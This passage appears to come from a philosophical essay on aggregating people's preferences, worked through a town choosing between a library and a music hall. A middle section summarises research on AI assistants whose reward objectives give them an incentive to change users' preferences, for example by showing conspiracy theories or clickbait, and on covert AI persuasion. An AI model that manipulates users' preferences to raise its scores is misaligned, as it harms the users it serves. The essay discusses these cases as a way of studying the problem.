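Defenders of the range rule include relative utilitarians, who think we should scale each person's VNM utilities from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, and then add them up. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive this view by weakening the conditions of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had proved that no acceptable way of combining people's rankings could meet them all. One of these conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that a choice must not depend on people's preferences about options that aren't available. Dhillon and Mertens mainly give up the part of it that prevents society from responding to how strongly people feel. To tell from Ana's choices how strongly she prefers the library to the hall, we have to look at how she ranks both of them against something else.

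Börgers and Choo (2017) give a simpler derivation in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*. They start with the Pareto condition and expected utility, then add three axioms. They consider how much of Ana's chance of getting her best outcome rather than her worst a planner would give up to improve Ben's chances slightly.

- This trade-off depends only on Ana's and Ben's preferences, and not on anybody else's. The planner can't favour Ben for being in a minority.
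- The trade-off doesn't change when people change their minds about an option that everyone regards as equivalent to the same lottery over the others. Given a wide enough variety of possible preferences, this prevents the planner from giving Ben less weight for having bad taste.
- The planner treats everyone symmetrically.

Together these axioms make the trade-off one for one, so everyone's 0-to-1 utilities have equal weight. A town that wants to protect minorities has a reason to reject the first axiom and therefore the derivation.

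Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give axioms for both the narrow and the broad version of the range rule. They point out that Arrow also assumed, without saying so, that removing an option never changes how the remaining ones rank. No rule can satisfy both this condition and the independence of irrelevant alternatives while meeting their requirements of rationality, anonymity and Pareto. They reach the narrow version by weakening the unstated assumption and the broad version by weakening independence.

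In the narrow version, the town may ignore any option that is "comparable" to the rest, meaning that each resident is indifferent between it and some lottery over the others. The office is comparable, since Ana likes it as much as the hall and Ben likes it as much as the library. Removing it leaves Ben's weight under the range rule at 2.0. Ben likes the archive less than every other option, so it is not comparable, and removing it raises his weight to 2.5. The variance rule fails even this narrow version, since removing the office lowered Ben's weight. Someone who finds the narrow version compelling should prefer the range rule despite Sophie's case.

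Arrow objected to the 0-to-1 scale because adding or removing options that nobody should choose can change the result. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, avoid this problem by measuring each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the lotteries that we can't improve for anyone without making someone else worse off. They show that this is the only rule that satisfies six axioms, including the Pareto condition, anonymity, a limited form of independence, and a requirement that copying the whole population doesn't change the loss per person. The weights follow from people's preferences alone, so nobody has to supply an interpersonal comparison or say what happens if the parties fail to agree.

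In the town, the frontier contains only the library, the hall and the lotteries between them. Ana's utilities there range from 0 to 10 and Ben's from 1 to 5, so Ben's weight is 2.5 and the two buildings tie. The rule also measures how far each option falls short of the best, as an average loss per person. The archive's loss is 0.125 and the office's is 0.5, so the office is four times as inefficient.

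Two residents with opposed favourites and no compromise option always tie under this rule. The result can still depend on an option the town doesn't choose. Suppose the building could house a rare-books room, worth 12 to Ana and 0 to Ben. No other option dominates it, so it widens Ana's range to 12 and Ben's to 5, and Ben's weight falls to 2.4. The library now beats both the hall and the rare-books room. The axioms determine the weights for any given set of options, but whoever draws up the list still has some control over the outcome.

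### From theories to people

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say their arguments bear on people as well as moral theories, but they mainly discuss theories. The mathematics is the same for both. The moral argument is in one way stronger for people, since we can be unfair to Ben but not to a theory. However, equal say differs from Hare's ideal of equal weight for equal interests. If Ben would lose far more than Ana, Hare would favour Ben, while a rule of equal influence might not. This difference matters less if there is no fact about who would lose more, as may be true of some theories. It is harder to believe there is no such fact when comparing a child at risk of malaria with an adult who would miss a sandwich.

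The conflict is clearest with a utility monster, a being Nozick imagined that gets enormously more out of any resource than anyone else does. Suppose Ben is one, and his preference for the hall is really a thousand times as strong as Ana's for the library. If the town weighs their preferences by true strength, he wins this dispute and almost every other. Under the range or variance rule, his weight is still 2.0 or 2.60, because his choices between lotteries haven't changed. Many people will welcome this protection from him.

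The same protection can work against someone in desperate need. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example in which four healthy children would each get 1,001 toys under one policy and 1,000 under another, while a fifth child has a fatal illness that only the second policy would cure. If we normalise over the two policies alone, the first scores 4 and the second scores 1. The remedy is to include possible outcomes in which one of the other children dies. If having one fewer toy then moves a healthy child a thousandth of the way from their best outcome to their worst, the first policy scores 4 and the second scores 4.996.

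Broad normalisation helps here because any of the children could have been the sick one, but it doesn't help someone who has more at stake in most decisions. A resident in a wheelchair, for example, may care intensely about almost everything the town builds because much of it shuts her out. If the town normalises over all its possible building decisions, her utilities are widely spread, so the rule shrinks them just as it would shrink a utility monster's. Telling the two apart requires the kind of comparison the rule was meant to replace.

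People with few wants raise the opposite problem. Suppose Eva is indifferent between 99 out of 100 equally likely options and mildly prefers the remaining one, while Ana strongly likes half of the options and strongly dislikes the rest. The range rule makes Eva's mild preference count as much as Ana's strong one. The variance rule makes it count about five times as much, because Eva's preferred option is ten standard deviations above the others and Ana's good options are only two above her bad ones. This is defensible as a way to divide influence, since Eva's preferences don't affect the choice among the other 99 options, but it is absurd as an estimate of how much she would lose. Her influence would also stay at five times Ana's as her preference weakened, then drop to nothing when it disappeared.

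People can also gain by lying about their preferences. MacAskill and colleagues accept that tactical voting is a real problem when we combine people's stated preferences, but point out that somebody who misstates a theory's ranking deceives only himself. Under the variance rule, Ana loses to Ben if both are honest. If she claims that the archive is worth no more to her than the hall, her reported utilities become 10, 0, 0 and 0, and their standard deviation falls from 5 to 4.33. This lowers Ben's weight to 2.26, so the town opens the library. Ana loses nothing by lying, since the town was never going to choose the archive. Ben can reply by claiming that he cares only about the hall, which brings the two buildings back to a tie. The range rule can be manipulated in the same way, since Ben can turn his defeat into a tie by saying that the library is no better than the archive. Only a strategy-proof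 mechanism, under which nobody can gain by misreporting, would remove the incentive to lie.

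## Choosing an act when the weights remain unknown

A town that distrusts every rule of equal influence has only a range of possible ratios between Ben's weight and Ana's, but it must still choose a use for the building. The most cautious response is to rank two options only when every ratio in the range gives the same ranking.

### When every ratio agrees

Sen (1970) observed in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* that economists had mostly considered two extremes: either we can compare people's welfare fully, or we can't compare it at all. Many ordinary judgements rely on something in between. Pivato (2010) recounts in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that Sen asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer no without knowing anybody's exact weight. If the fire gave Nero 10 units of welfare and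 took 10 from each of a million others, it would be good overall only if his weight were more than a million times theirs.

Sen's proposal, partial comparability, uses all the weights that we can't rule out. One option ranks above another if its total is at least as high on all of these weights and higher on some. If the town is sure that the ratio lies between 1 and 2, the library ranks above the hall, because the break-even ratio is 2.5. If the range is 1 to 5, the library wins by 11 to 5 at a ratio of 1 and the hall wins by 25 to 15 at a ratio of 5, so neither ranks above the other.

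How often this happens depends on the range. The four uses of the building make six pairs, and the Pareto condition alone ranks three of them. A range of 1 to 5 also ranks the archive above the office, and a range of 1 to 2 ranks all six pairs. For a more general estimate, suppose the town faces many yes-or-no decisions, and that Ana's and Ben's gains from saying yes are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. They will disagree on half of the decisions, and the Pareto condition leaves all of those open. A range of 1 to 5 leaves 20% of all the decisions open, and a range of 1 to 2 leaves 12.5%.

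The problem is harder for larger groups. Suppose a hundred residents each have a weight somewhere between 1 and 5, and a policy gives some of them one unit and takes one unit from the others. Under Sen's rule, the town can rank the policy above doing nothing only if it would still be better when every winner has a weight of 1 and every loser a weight of 5, which requires at least 84 winners. The rule counts this case even though it is extremely improbable if the errors in people's weights are independent. Pivato gives more encouraging examples, such as a plague in which very rough comparisons are enough to decide whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions.

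Unranked options are not equally good. If they were, any small improvement would break the tie. But if the town adds a reading room that is worth one more unit to Ana, the break-even ratio only rises to 2.75, and the library and the hall are still unranked. Swapping freely between unranked options is therefore risky. With a range of 1 to 5, the town could exchange the library for the hall and later the hall for the archive, since neither pair is ranked. It would then have the archive, which is worse than the library on every ratio. The town can avoid this by remembering what it has given up, but it still wouldn't know whether to choose the library or the hall in the first place.

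### Averaging over the ratios

Averaging over unknown weights can favor different acts depending on whose weight is fixed at 1. Suppose the town thinks the ratio of Ben's weight to Ana's is equally likely to be 1 or 5. If Ana's weight is fixed at 1, Ben's is either 1 or 5, which averages 3, so the town should open the hall. But if Ben's weight is fixed at 1, Ana's is either 1 or 0.2, which averages 0.6. The ratio is then 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so the town should open the library.

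| Fixed weight | Option | Total if the ratio is 1 | Total if the ratio is 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's is 1 | Library | 11 | 15 | 13 |
| Ana's is 1 | Music hall | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Ben's is 1 | Library | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| Ben's is 1 | Music hall | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both calculations use the same beliefs about the ratio. The only difference is that fixing Ben's weight divides every total in the ratio-5 column by five, which has the same effect as making that ratio one-fifth as likely. More generally, if we multiply the first two totals in that column by k, the hall has the higher average whenever k is above 0.6, but beliefs about the ratio alone don't determine k.

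This resembles a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one and call the amount inside x. The other contains either 2x or x/2, so it seems that it contains 1.25x on average and that you should switch. But by the same argument, you should then switch back. The mistake is that x stands for different amounts in the two cases. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, switching either gains or loses $10, so there is no reason to do it.

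Tomasik applies the puzzle to moral weights in *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*. One button spares a human from pain and another spares two elephants. He supposes that it is equally likely that all animals count the same and that they count in proportion to their neurons. He gives an elephant a quarter as many neurons as a human, a figure he notes is out of date. Measured in human units, helping the elephants is worth 2 or 1/2, for an average of 1.25, so it beats helping the human. Measured in units of two elephants, helping the human is worth an average of 1.25, so the ranking reverses.

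We can solve the puzzle for money by counting in dollars. Tomasik thinks a similar approach works for moral weights when we are unsure only about the facts. If happiness consisted of a certain kind of neural firing, and we had measured it in humans but not in elephants, averaging over the possible measurements would be fine. But if we are unsure which moral standard to apply, each standard has its own arbitrary unit, so combining them is the same problem as comparing Ana's utility with Ben's.

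### Choosing a unit

If there is a fact about how strong Ana's and Ben's preferences are, the right unit depends on what the town is unsure of. Suppose the councillors have known Ana for years and Ben has just moved in. They know how much the library means to Ana and are unsure only how strong Ben's preference is, so they should fix Ana's unit and open the hall. If Ana is the newcomer, they should fix Ben's unit and open the library. Shiller makes a similar point about two charities in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights*. If an oracle tells us that one charity does ten times as much good as the other, when we had thought it was five times, we could raise our opinion of the first or lower our opinion of the second, and we can't tell which to do from the ratio alone.

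For comparisons between species, some people argue that we should always use a human's weight as the fixed unit. St. Jules, in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, reasons that we know directly how bad our own suffering is, and that learning how many neurons we have doesn't make it better or worse. We understand a chicken's suffering only by comparison with ours, so the chicken's weight is the one that should vary. Also, because a chicken might not matter at all, a human's expected weight in chicken units would be infinite or undefined, and we couldn't use it to make decisions.

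This argument doesn't help the town, because Ana and Ben each know their own preferences directly. If Ana fixes her own unit, she concludes that the town should open the hall for Ben, while Ben, if he fixes his, concludes that it should open the library for Ana. An online commenter on Shiller's essay raises the same difficulty with a human and an alien, each of whom calculates that the other is worth more. Shiller replies that their disagreement isn't strange, because each knows only their own experience and so has different evidence. That may be right about the human and the alien, but the council still has to decide whose calculation to use.

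Another commenter imagines somebody who has forgotten what any experience is like and is indifferent between helping a human and helping an alien, so they would accept a penny to choose the human. Once they remember what their own experiences are like, they use those experiences as their unit and pay two pennies to switch to the alien, so they are sure to lose a penny. St. Jules points out that no human starts from such a position. Shiller thinks we should begin with probabilities for how strong each experience is, and not just for their ratio. If each could have a strength of either 1 or 2, and we know that one is twice the other, finding out that our own is 2 tells us that the other is 1, so the odds need not stay even once we know our own strength.

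The town could also look for a unit that treats Ana and Ben alike. If it keeps the product of their weights at 1, their weights are 1 and 1 when the ratio is 1, and 0.447 and 2.236 when it is 5. Averaging each person's weight gives a ratio of 2.24, the square root of 5, so the library narrowly wins. The library also wins if the town equalises the range of totals under the two ratios, which sets k at 0.5. Tomasik objects that this use of the range rule would probably require someone unsure whether to care only about themselves or about all animals to be selfish, because it is much easier to move one's own welfare some fraction of the way from worst to best than to do the same for every animal on Earth.

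Rather than average, Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in his head, in which factions with different moral weights bargain and divide his charitable resources. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop an approach of this kind for cases like that of Jane, who is giving away her fortune and torn between two moral theories. On their approach, she divides her resources in proportion to her confidence in each. A building is harder to divide than a fortune, but if the town has many decisions to make, a faction that believes the ratio is 1 could give way on street lamps in return for the library. With only one decision, the factions might have to draw lots.

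### Lerner's case for equal shares

In the 1940s the economist Abba Lerner argued that ignorance about people's utilities is a reason to treat them equally. In his example, a planner has a fixed sum of money to share out and knows which utility functions people have, but not who has which. Lerner assumed that every way of matching functions to people is equally likely, and that an extra dollar never adds more utility than the one before. He proved that equal shares then have the highest expected total utility.

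Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, gives an example that we can apply to Ana and Ben. The town has $100 to share between them. One of them gets utility equal to the number of dollars received, and the other gets the square root of that number. If each receives $50, the total utility is 50 + 7.07 = 57.07, regardless of who has which function. If one receives $99.75 and the other $0.25, the total is either 100.25 or 10.24, and the average of these is about 55.2.

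The proof compares what the holder of each utility function, whoever that is, can expect from the two splits. Under the unequal split, the person with the square-root function is equally likely to receive $99.75 or $0.25, which is $50 on average. Since extra dollars add less and less utility, $50 for certain is worth more to that person than the gamble. The person with the other function is indifferent between the two. Sen later showed that the result doesn't require adding up utilities and also holds if the planner cares about inequality in utility, as long as everyone counts alike.

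Some of the assumptions are easy to question. For example, equal shares might shrink the sum by making people work less. But according to Thistle's *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007), the most controversial assumption is that all the matchings are equally likely. Stewart quotes the economist J. de V. Graaff's complaint that "from absolute ignorance we can derive nothing but absolute ignorance." Sen and others replied with a version that needs no probabilities because it uses the maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst case. Equal shares guarantee 57.07, while the unequal split could yield as little as 10.24.

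But maximin is extremely cautious. Stewart describes a choice between an option that yields 0.000001 in all of a hundred possible cases and one that yields 0.0000001 in the first case and 10⁶⁰ in each of the others. Maximin selects the first option. He therefore tries a third way to represent complete ignorance, admitting every possible probability distribution instead of picking one. Several decision rules extend expected utility to this setting, and most of them permit equal shares. But some also permit the split of $99.75 and $0.25, so fewer rules require equal shares than permit them.

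Lerner's argument has a further limitation that matters more for the building: it supports equal shares of something divisible, such as money, but gives no reason to choose one person over another when only one of them can get what they want. Lerner's planner doesn't know who has which utility function, but the functions on the list already share a common scale, which the town lacks. Suppose we supply one by assuming that one resident's preference between the library and the hall is strong and the other's is weak, and that we have no idea whose is whose. The expected gain from pleasing either resident is then the same, so the two buildings tie.

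### Limiting regret

Minimax regret is a less pessimistic rule than maximin. An option's regret at a given ratio is the gap between its total and the best total available at that ratio. The town chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose again that the ratio lies between 1 and 5. In Ana's unit, the library's largest regret is 10, when the ratio is 5, and the hall's is 6, when it is 1. To minimize the largest regret, the town should therefore open the hall. In Ben's unit, the library's largest regret is only 2 and the hall's is still 6, so the same rule favours the library. Maximin also depends on the unit, but it favours the library in Ana's unit and the hall in Ben's. Drawing lots can reduce the largest regret, but the lottery that minimizes it still depends on the unit, giving the library a 37.5% chance in Ana's unit and a 75% chance in Ben's.

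We can make the unit irrelevant by measuring regret as a ratio instead of a difference. If the ratio of weights is 5, the hall's total is 1.67 times the library's, whichever unit we use. If the ratio is 1, the library's total is 2.2 times the hall's, so the library has the smaller worst-case regret. But this measure depends on the zero points, which made no difference to the plain sum. If we add 20 to each of Ana's utilities, which changes none of her preferences, the two figures become 1.29 and 1.24, and the town should open the hall.

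### Multiplying utilities

The town doesn't need a common unit if it multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Tripling Ben's utilities triples every product, so the ranking stays the same. The mathematician John Nash proposed this method as a solution to bargaining problems, and Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura later used the product to rank options for a whole society.

Let each person's worst outcome have a utility of 0, as in the original table. The library's product is 10 × 1 = 10. The other three products are all 0, because each of those options leaves somebody with nothing. If the town may draw lots, it can do better. When the library has probability p and the hall has the rest, Ana's expected utility is 10p and Ben's is p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. The product is

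10p(5 − 4p) = 50p − 40p²

which is highest at p = 50/80 = 0.625. Ana then expects 6.25 units and Ben 2.5, for a product of 15.6.

Maximising the product of people's utilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so a gain matters more when it goes to someone who has little utility, measured from that person's own zero. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes a family of rules with increasing aversion to inequality, from the plain sum, through the product, to the rule based only on the worst-off person's utility.

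The result of using the product depends heavily on the zero points. Suppose the town measures Ben's gains from the office, where his utility is 1, instead of from the archive. The library's chance falls from 0.625 to 0.5. If Ana's zero is 12.5 units lower, perhaps because we have thought of something much worse that could happen to her, the town should open the hall for certain. If Ben's zero is 3 units lower instead, it should open the library for certain. Lowering a person's zero makes that person look better off already, so using the product favours the other person. Someone who distrusts comparisons of units may find it no easier to say which outcome for Ana is as good as a given outcome for Ben.

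The product doesn't get rid of weights either. We can raise each person's utility to a power before multiplying, and a higher power gives that person more influence. If Ben's utility has a power of 2 and Ana's has a power of 1, the library's chance falls from 62.5% to 41.7%. In the formula wᵢ = mᵢcᵢ, the product makes the conversion, c, unnecessary, but the town still has to choose the importance, m. The product also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. With equal powers, the library's chance is 62.5% even if Ben's preferences are really a thousand times as strong as Ana's.

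Ranking options by their product also violates the VNM axiom of independence, which implies that a lottery can't be better than both of its prizes. The product ranks the lottery above both the library and the hall. People who share Diamond's view of fair lotteries will welcome this, but this ranking also leads to plans that the town will later want to abandon. Suppose there is an even chance that the county will take over the building and turn it into an archive. If it doesn't, the town must choose the library or the hall without drawing lots. Planning for the library gives Ana 10 units for certain and Ben an expected 0.5, for a product of 5. Planning for the hall gives Ana an expected 5 units and Ben 2.5, for a product of 12.5, so the town plans for the hall. If the county then declines the building, the library's product is 10 and the hall's is 0, so the town prefers the library.

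Scott Garrabrant defends a view he calls geometric rationality, which uses products of this kind and rejects independence. He would have the town keep to its plan. On his view, Ana had a good chance of getting what she wanted, so it is fair for Ben to have his turn even though she did not get it. This is attractive if Ana and Ben agreed to the plan in advance. It is less attractive if they never discussed it, because the town would then be refusing Ana the library because of an archive that never opened.

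### Whether people favour the sum or the product

Moore and colleagues tested which rule better matches people's intuitions. They asked US participants to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally sized groups. The proposals would reduce waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or add years to people's lives. Participants had to pick the "best compromise".

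In one example, the first proposal cuts the cost of a visit by $51 for one group and $1 for each of the other two. The second cuts it by $1 for the first group and $101 for each of the others. The third cuts it by $51 for everyone. The second has the highest sum, $203 compared with $153 for the third, but the third has by far the highest product.

When the benefits could only be 1, 51 or 101, the proposal with the highest sum differed from the one with the highest product in 162 of 19,657 scenarios, or 0.8%. When benefits could be any number from 1 to 101, the two differed about 17% of the time. For the main test, the researchers used 18 scenarios in which they differed, each in four versions with three answers per version, for 216 answers in each condition. Some participants saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area. Others saw a three-dimensional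 chart in which the proposal with the highest product filled the largest volume. The rest saw both charts or neither.

| Participants' choice when the rules disagreed | With charts (range over three conditions) | Without charts |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal with the highest product | 67–76% | 54% |
| Proposal with the highest sum | 11–18% | 17% |

The product did well even when participants saw only the chart that favoured the sum. It also did better than the rule based only on the worst-off group and sums with a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty. The answers given without charts are less reliable. When the same proposal had the highest sum and the highest product, only 42% of participants without charts chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

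The results are weaker evidence against adding utilities than they appear, because the numbers were dollars, days and years rather than utilities. Someone who thinks that each extra dollar matters less than the one before can add utilities and still choose $51 for everyone. If utility is the logarithm of the benefit, adding utilities gives the same ranking as multiplying benefits. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged participants to look for a proposal that gave every group something. All three groups' benefits were in the same units, so participants never had to choose without knowing how one group's gains compared with another's.

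## When preferences and weights change over time

Converting a building takes years, so the town has to choose using preferences that Ana and Ben may no longer have when the building opens. Ben may take up reading, for example. Even if their preferences stay the same, the ratio of their weights may change. When people differ in their beliefs or patience, a plan that suits them all changes their relative weights over time.

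### Past, present and later selves

Suppose Ana wanted the library for nine years and has preferred the hall for the last year. If every year's preference counts equally, her old wish outweighs her present one by nine to one, and she gets a library she no longer wants. Hardly anyone would accept that result, but it is hard to say why, because on the standard preference view an event can satisfy a preference long after its holder has stopped thinking about it.

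Some preferences are conditional on their own persistence. A person who wants to swim this evening usually wants to only if they will still feel like it then, so nothing is lost if the desire fades. Parfit gives the example of someone who wanted above all, when young, to be a poet, and later lost interest. That ambition was not conditional on its own persistence. We might still set it aside if it rested on a view about poetry that the person now rejects, but this reason does not apply if the ambition faded without any such change of view.

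If the town counted only present preferences, it would also have to ignore the preferences Ana will have when the building opens, which seem to matter more than any others. The philosopher Krister Bykvist considers a harder case, in which the choice shapes the later preference. Someone will wish to be single if they marry, and married if they don't. He argues that a life should be judged only by how you would feel about it while leading it. Neither life will please this person, so it seems they should choose the one they would mind less. That requires comparing the strength of preferences between two possible selves, which choices between lotteries can't reveal, just as they can't reveal how the strength of Ana's preferences compares with that of Ben's.

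Richard Pettigrew accepts the parallel. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like the members of a group, and says the person should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose present Ben gets 5 from the hall and 1 from the library, and the reverse is true for later Ben. If present Ben has a share s of Ben's total weight, Ben's combined preference for the hall is 4s − 4(1 − s) = 8s − 4 units. If Ben's weight is three times Ana's, the hall wins only if 3(8s − 4) > 10, so present Ben needs more than 11/12 of Ben's weight. Pettigrew's proposal makes the choice explicit, but the town, which already lacked weights for different people, now also needs weights for each person's different selves.

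### Preferences shaped by deprivation

People also come to want less because they have had little. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster asks why satisfying wants should be the test of a just society if a lack of options has already shaped those wants. He distinguishes this process, which happens without a person's awareness, from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, as the Stoics recommended.

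Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for decades. The men moved on to lighter and better-paid work, which was closed to women, and Jayamma did not protest because she thought this was just how things were. If surveyed, she would have reported few unmet preferences. Nussbaum concludes that a government should secure a list of basic capabilities for everyone, whether or not people have learned to want them.

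In the town example, suppose Ben would have valued the hall at 5, but values it at only 2 because he has been turned away from concerts for years. This raises the break-even ratio from 2.5 to 10. The case for treating him badly again therefore gets stronger the more badly the town has already treated him.

A moral theory shouldn't discard every preference that has adapted to circumstances, though. Someone who loses the use of their legs and comes to love chess has adapted too, and it would be insulting to tell them that their love of chess doesn't count. Elster's distinction helps with clear cases, but most people could not say whether they talked themselves into a taste or drifted into it. Another approach is to idealise the preference by asking what Ben would want with more options and information, but the answer may depend on how he became better informed.

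### Satisfying people by changing them

Deprivation changes people's wants without anybody planning it. A planner who maximises satisfaction has a reason to do the same thing on purpose.

With Ben's original utilities and a ratio of 3, the hall scores 15 and the library 13. But the town could open the library and get Ben to prefer it. If his utilities for the two buildings swap, and his new units match his old ones, the library scores 10 + 3 × 5 = 25. Ben ends up as satisfied as the hall would have made him, and Ana is satisfied too, but the formula doesn't take into account how Ben came to want the library.

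The gain from converting Ben also grows with time. If the numbers are utilities for one year and converting him takes five years of talks and leaflets, the town loses 2 units a year compared with opening the hall, or 10 in all, and recovers them in the first year after he is converted. Fehige's view, which counts only frustrated preferences, doesn't protect Ben, because once converted he has no frustrated preference about the building. He may also prefer not to have his preferences changed in this way. The town can count that preference too, but anyone able to change his taste in buildings can perhaps change that preference as well.

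Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the problem for AI assistants in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person scores each of the assistant's actions, the scores depend on the person's state of mind, and the assistant's actions can change that state. In one example, the assistant can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later one at +100. If the assistant adds up the scores as Bob gives them, the total is zero after two showings and positive from the third. Before the first showing, Bob would want never to see this material, even if he became a believer, but as a believer he would always want to see it, so no policy is best by both standards.

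They compare eight objectives that an assistant might have, which differ mainly in whose scores count.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final | The person at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves the person content |
| Initial | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences |
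| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping people to improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the assistant must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, and makes the assistant less capable |
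| Privileged | One "correct" version of the person | Somebody must choose the version |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version the person could become, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Scoring by initial preferences is not a safe way to remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's poet into a case where Derek wants to write poetry, hasn't started, and would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there, though he would later rate it at −10 per step. Asking people again from time to time may not help either. If Bob is already a believer when the assistant first asks, it will keep him one, and he will continue to approve.

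Making the assistant more short-sighted rules out slow campaigns like the town's five years of leaflets, but it can also encourage clickbait. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and damages the user's trust only later, so a short-sighted recommender chooses it when a far-sighted one might not.

The last objective in the table is the most cautious, but it would not protect Ben from attempts to change his preferences. Ana, the present Ben and the converted Ben all prefer the library to an empty building, so the objective permits opening the library and then trying to convert Ben. It guarantees only that nobody does worse than under inaction, which is a very weak guarantee for the town because inaction leaves the building empty.

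All these examples are small and invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They also support the more general point that the same numbers can describe good and bad influence. If we replace the conspiracy theories with algebra lessons that a pupil hates at first and later enjoys, the −100 and +100 can stay the same. To tell teaching from manipulation, we have to look at how the change came about, which a theory that counts only satisfaction cannot take into account.

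### How stable preferences are

How much this matters in practice depends on how easily preferences change. They shift a little even when nobody is trying to influence them. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a scarce kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life they would gain and time spent waiting. Participants faced 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices recurred with the patients and features in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

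On easy cases, people gave the same answer more than 99% of the time. On the three controversial cases in the second study, they departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time, so asking each person only once would record the less usual answer from about one in eight. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six cases. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person on different days predicted the same choice for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 89% for a simulated person who followed fixed rules and about 75% for two different people.

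Carelessness does not seem to explain the reversals, since people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. Reversals were most common where the person's other answers implied that the two patients were nearly tied, which makes them less worrying, because a mistake about a near-tie does the person little harm. But the town's decision can be close even when Ben's own preference isn't. His utility for the library came from a single answer, in which he was indifferent between the library and a one-in-five chance of the hall. If he had said two in five on another day, his preference for the hall would be 3 units instead of 4, and the break-even ratio would be 3.33. With a ratio of 3, the town would then open the library.

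Deliberate persuasion moves people further, at least briefly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political. AI shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by 7.

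These persuasive effects mostly wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

Slow, hidden persuasion did much worse than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

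Both studies suggest that the town's leaflets would have trouble changing Ben's mind permanently. But they measured opinions about policy, which depend on what people believe as well as what they want, and tastes formed over years of using a building may behave differently. The first study also bears on whether a change of mind deserves respect. AI was more persuasive when it made more factual claims, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, so someone won over this way has more information but isn't necessarily better informed.

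### How beliefs change the weights

Now suppose Ana's and Ben's preferences never change, and the town has settled on a ratio of 3. The weights can still shift, because Ana and Ben expect different things to happen.

Ana is 90% sure that it will rain on the day of the decision, and Ben puts the chance at 30%. Neither cares about the weather, but the town can make a plan that depends on it. Ana and Ben each judge the plans below by their own beliefs.

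| Plan | Ana expects | Ben expects | Total at a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, whatever the weather | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Library, whatever the weather | 10 | 1 | 13 |
| Draw lots, with a 60% chance of the hall | 4 | 3.4 | 14.2 |
| Library if it rains, hall if it doesn't | 9 | 3.8 | 20.4 |

The plan that depends on the weather has the highest total, and both residents prefer it to drawing lots. It is in effect a bet that each of them expects to win.

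Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove a general result about such plans. Call a plan efficient if no other plan is better for one person without being worse for another, when each judges by their own beliefs. We can mark every plan as a point on a graph, with Ana's expected utility along one axis and Ben's along the other. Since the town may also draw lots between plans, the points fill a region with no dents in its edge. Every efficient plan lies on the outer edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives a pair of weights. So an efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities:

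Σₑ Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(e)uᵢ(a(e))

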